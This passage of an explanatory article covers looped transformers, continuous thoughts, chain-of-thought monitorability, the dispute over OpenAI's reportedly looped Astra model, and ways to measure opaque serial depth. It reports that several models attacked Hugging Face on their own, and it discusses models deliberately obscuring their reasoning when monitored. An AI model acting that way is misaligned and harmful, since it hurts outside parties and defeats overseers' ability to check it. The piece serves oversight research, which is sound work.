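The closing layers can decode the state after any loop, so researchers can check the loops for step-by-step reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for arithmetic problems with an intermediate result, using both the logit lens and the model's own closing layers. It tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked among all tokens. If the model calculated step by step, the intermediate result should rise first and then give way to the final one. The paper found limited evidence of this. The decoded tokens depended heavily on the decoding method and on which of the four layers a state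 came from. Extra loops also improved accuracy only slightly, and the model did much better when it wrote out its reasoning. The model may do little step-by-step arithmetic in its loops, or it may do so in a form that neither method detects.

### The report and the objections

The Information published its report on September 1, 2026. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the tests of unwritten two-hop and three-hop reasoning, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

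The objectors worried about losing the written chain of thought as a way to oversee AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had described monitoring it as an imperfect but promising way to catch an intent to misbehave. The paper warned that this monitorability might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Pachocki was one of the paper's co-authors.

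*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) collected several of the objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. Other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

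Companies have a strong reason to use loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping lets a model do more computation between one token and the next, but the model still produces a token each time it finishes its loops, and it can use those tokens to write out its reasoning. Kahn's article therefore goes too far when it describes the final answer as a looped model's only readable output.

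### Pachocki's factor of two

Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Astra*, he called such monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

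His statement about depth covered all of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra. Hashim explains that this might be reassuring because GPT-4, from 2023, could not do much in a single step. A model at most twice as deep should therefore still have to write down much of its reasoning.

But GPT-4 is an old point of comparison. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4. The researchers consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If, for example, GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Astra's predecessor 70 and Astra 190, Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but 2.7 times as deep as its predecessor. They estimate that even a doubling of depth would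 equal years of growth in standard models.

However, a looped model is not necessarily deeper than one without loops, since two runs through 60 layers are about as deep as one run through 120. Whether Astra uses loops therefore matters less than how much computation it can do between readable steps.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI reported in its September 3 system card for Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

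Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) examined the same question. According to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he found no evidence that looping was the cause. He thought it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs less written reasoning. He noted that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

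This is a good explanation for shorter chains of thought, but more loops could also shorten them by letting a model skip written steps. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models with and without loops and compare them at the same level of ability.

In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors. It uses two indirect measures of how hard a model will be to monitor:

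- The first is how well the model reasons without writing anything down. This improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better prediction of the next token in ordinary text.
- The second is how well the model can control what its chain of thought looks like. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by models can both increase this ability. Earlier work by OpenAI explains the danger, which is that a model might deliberately obscure its reasoning when it knows that someone is monitoring it.

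OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Perplexity falls as developers improve their models, so unwritten reasoning should get better even without loops, as Pachocki had argued. But architecture matters too, which was the critics' concern.

The study's summary doesn't name the architectural changes or connect them with Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) gives looping as an example of a change that can add to the effect of lower perplexity, but describes Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

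### A small network with a depth of nine

In March, six months before the dispute, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a network's computation into simple operations rather than counting layers, because it is often unclear what counts as a layer. Each operation either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to it.

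Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero:

| Part of the network | Longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply by weights (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply by weights (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
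| Total | | 9 |

Adding four products takes two steps, because the network can add them in pairs at the same time and then add the two results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so widening the layers adds little depth. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each long sum would take 10 steps, and the total would rise from 9 to 25.

The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table of every possible input and output would count as a shallow circuit and make the measure useless. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

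Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computational path between steps that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable steps are the tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning does a very long computation overall, but the part between consecutive tokens is never longer than one pass through the network.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum of about 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. Doubling the context would raise the bound by only 20.

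Depth matters for multi-hop reasoning because each hop needs the result of the one before it, so a model can't run the hops in parallel. But a single lookup takes many operations, so 11,662 operations allow far fewer than 11,662 hops. The language models that Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four hops without writing out the steps.

### Why continuous thoughts multiply the depth

In an ordinary transformer, information can move to a later layer or a later token, but it can return to the first layer only as a written token. An opaque path therefore passes through each layer at most once, however long the text. With L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers, the path's length grows in proportion to L(log T + log D).

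A continuous thought feeds the last hidden state back into the first layer. If people can't read that state, the path continues through each later pass. With n continuous thoughts, the bound grows in proportion to n × L(log T + log D). If Gemma 3 27B used six, as CODI does, its bound would be about 6 × 11,662, or 70,000. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, it would be about 11.7 million. With 1,000 written tokens instead, it would stay at 11,662.

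Other designs add different paths:

| Design | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | one pass through the network |
| Whole network looped k times per token | k passes |
| n continuous thoughts | about n passes |
| Memory of unreadable vectors that the model keeps between conversations | no fixed limit |

Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version of their model in which different loops share the states that attention stores. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this version is much deeper. An early loop at one token can use what a late loop produced at the previous token, so the opaque path can run through the loops again at every token. The path then grows with the length of the text, even if the number of loops per token stays small. Pachocki's figure rules out extensive use of this design in Astra if it counts all such paths, but not if it counts only the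 layers behind a single token.

### Two depths for DiffusionGemma

The result also depends heavily on which steps we mark as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) works this out for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts a whole block of text at once. The model starts with random tokens and revises the entire block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, like the earlier mixture of Athens and Sparta.

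The upper bounds below, which come from an automatic calculator, are for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is based on all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

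To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information in the mixtures. They kept token probabilities above 3% and made the rest equal. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the finer detail wasn't necessary for those tasks.

They then looked at the tokens above 3% in responses to 800 prompts from users. Even in the first revisions, they could classify more than 85% of these tokens as guesses about the final text. A token counted as a guess if it matched the final token at its own position or within ten positions on either side, or had a similar meaning. This is reasonable evidence that people can read most of the content, but the test is lenient, since a common word like "the" can easily match a nearby position by luck, and the remaining tokens could be important.

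In a set of tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This may be partly because its answers spanned many blocks, and the model passes finished blocks on as ordinary text.

Within a block, the final text can leave out a step that the model needed. In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but write "Gold" in place of a number's last digit whenever that digit was 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 is visible in the saved drafts but not in the finished text.

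### Redwood's rule for readable steps

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Their version of the measure, which first appeared in an earlier form on Redwood's blog on September 10, counts a step as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
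2. The model has not gained new kinds of output since, such as vectors or invented tokens.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different type of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn each hidden state into text and back, and then present the text as a chain of thought. If the text preserved nearly everything in the vectors, the model would still be reasoning in vectors.

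By this rule, DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth, because its mixtures are a new kind of output. Sheffield and colleagues value the work of Engels and colleagues but doubt that such methods can replace a written chain of thought. They also expect the methods to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues themselves warn against applying their result to other designs, because DiffusionGemma's vectors are designed to stay close to those of ordinary tokens.

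The two definitions of depth can give different results even for a simple mixture of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would generally count such a mixture as readable if the model's training hasn't changed, but under Redwood's rule it would be unreadable. A model that reasons in 1,000 mixtures could therefore have a depth of one pass by the first definition and 1,000 by the second. The invented codes described in the previous section, which replaced continuous thoughts, would also be unreadable under Redwood's rule, although a decoder can turn them into text.

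Redwood's rule can also err in the other direction, because it still counts chain-of-thought tokens as readable if reinforcement learning turns them into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. The rule therefore helps developers decide what to build, but they still have to test the finished model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two such tests. The first checks whether people, or a monitoring model, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone. The second replaces the step with a paraphrase. If the model relies only on meanings that people understand, it should do just as well. A worse result is harder to interpret, because a paraphrase may also remove useful hedging words or be unfamiliar to the model.

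### Depth a design allows and reasoning a model does

Published depths are upper bounds, and they depend on how researchers count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 4,442 operations across the layers of Gemma 3 1B. Sheffield and colleagues allow more complex operations and combine steps where they can, so they count 1,922 for the same layers. Some designs also distort the count. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, to a flaw in their definition, because much of that depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

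For models with secret designs, they therefore recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, measuring both the same way. Pachocki's multiple was relative to GPT-4, whose design OpenAI has never published, so outsiders can't convert it into a depth or check it.

A high bound also doesn't show that a model uses the depth. Coconut's continuous thoughts multiply its bound, yet it solved just as many ProsQA puzzles when researchers removed them. A low bound limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but models can learn to do more unwritten reasoning within it while the architecture stays the same, as in OpenAI's finding about perplexity. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitoring and unwritten reasoning.

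Readable steps may also leave the reasoning between them unexplained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model whose first draft contains "The answer is 8" and whose next draft contains "The answer is 7". The drafts show that the model changed its answer, but not why. A written chain of thought often includes the reason, because models learn from text in which people explain their reasoning. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure this advantage, so two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how well people understand them.
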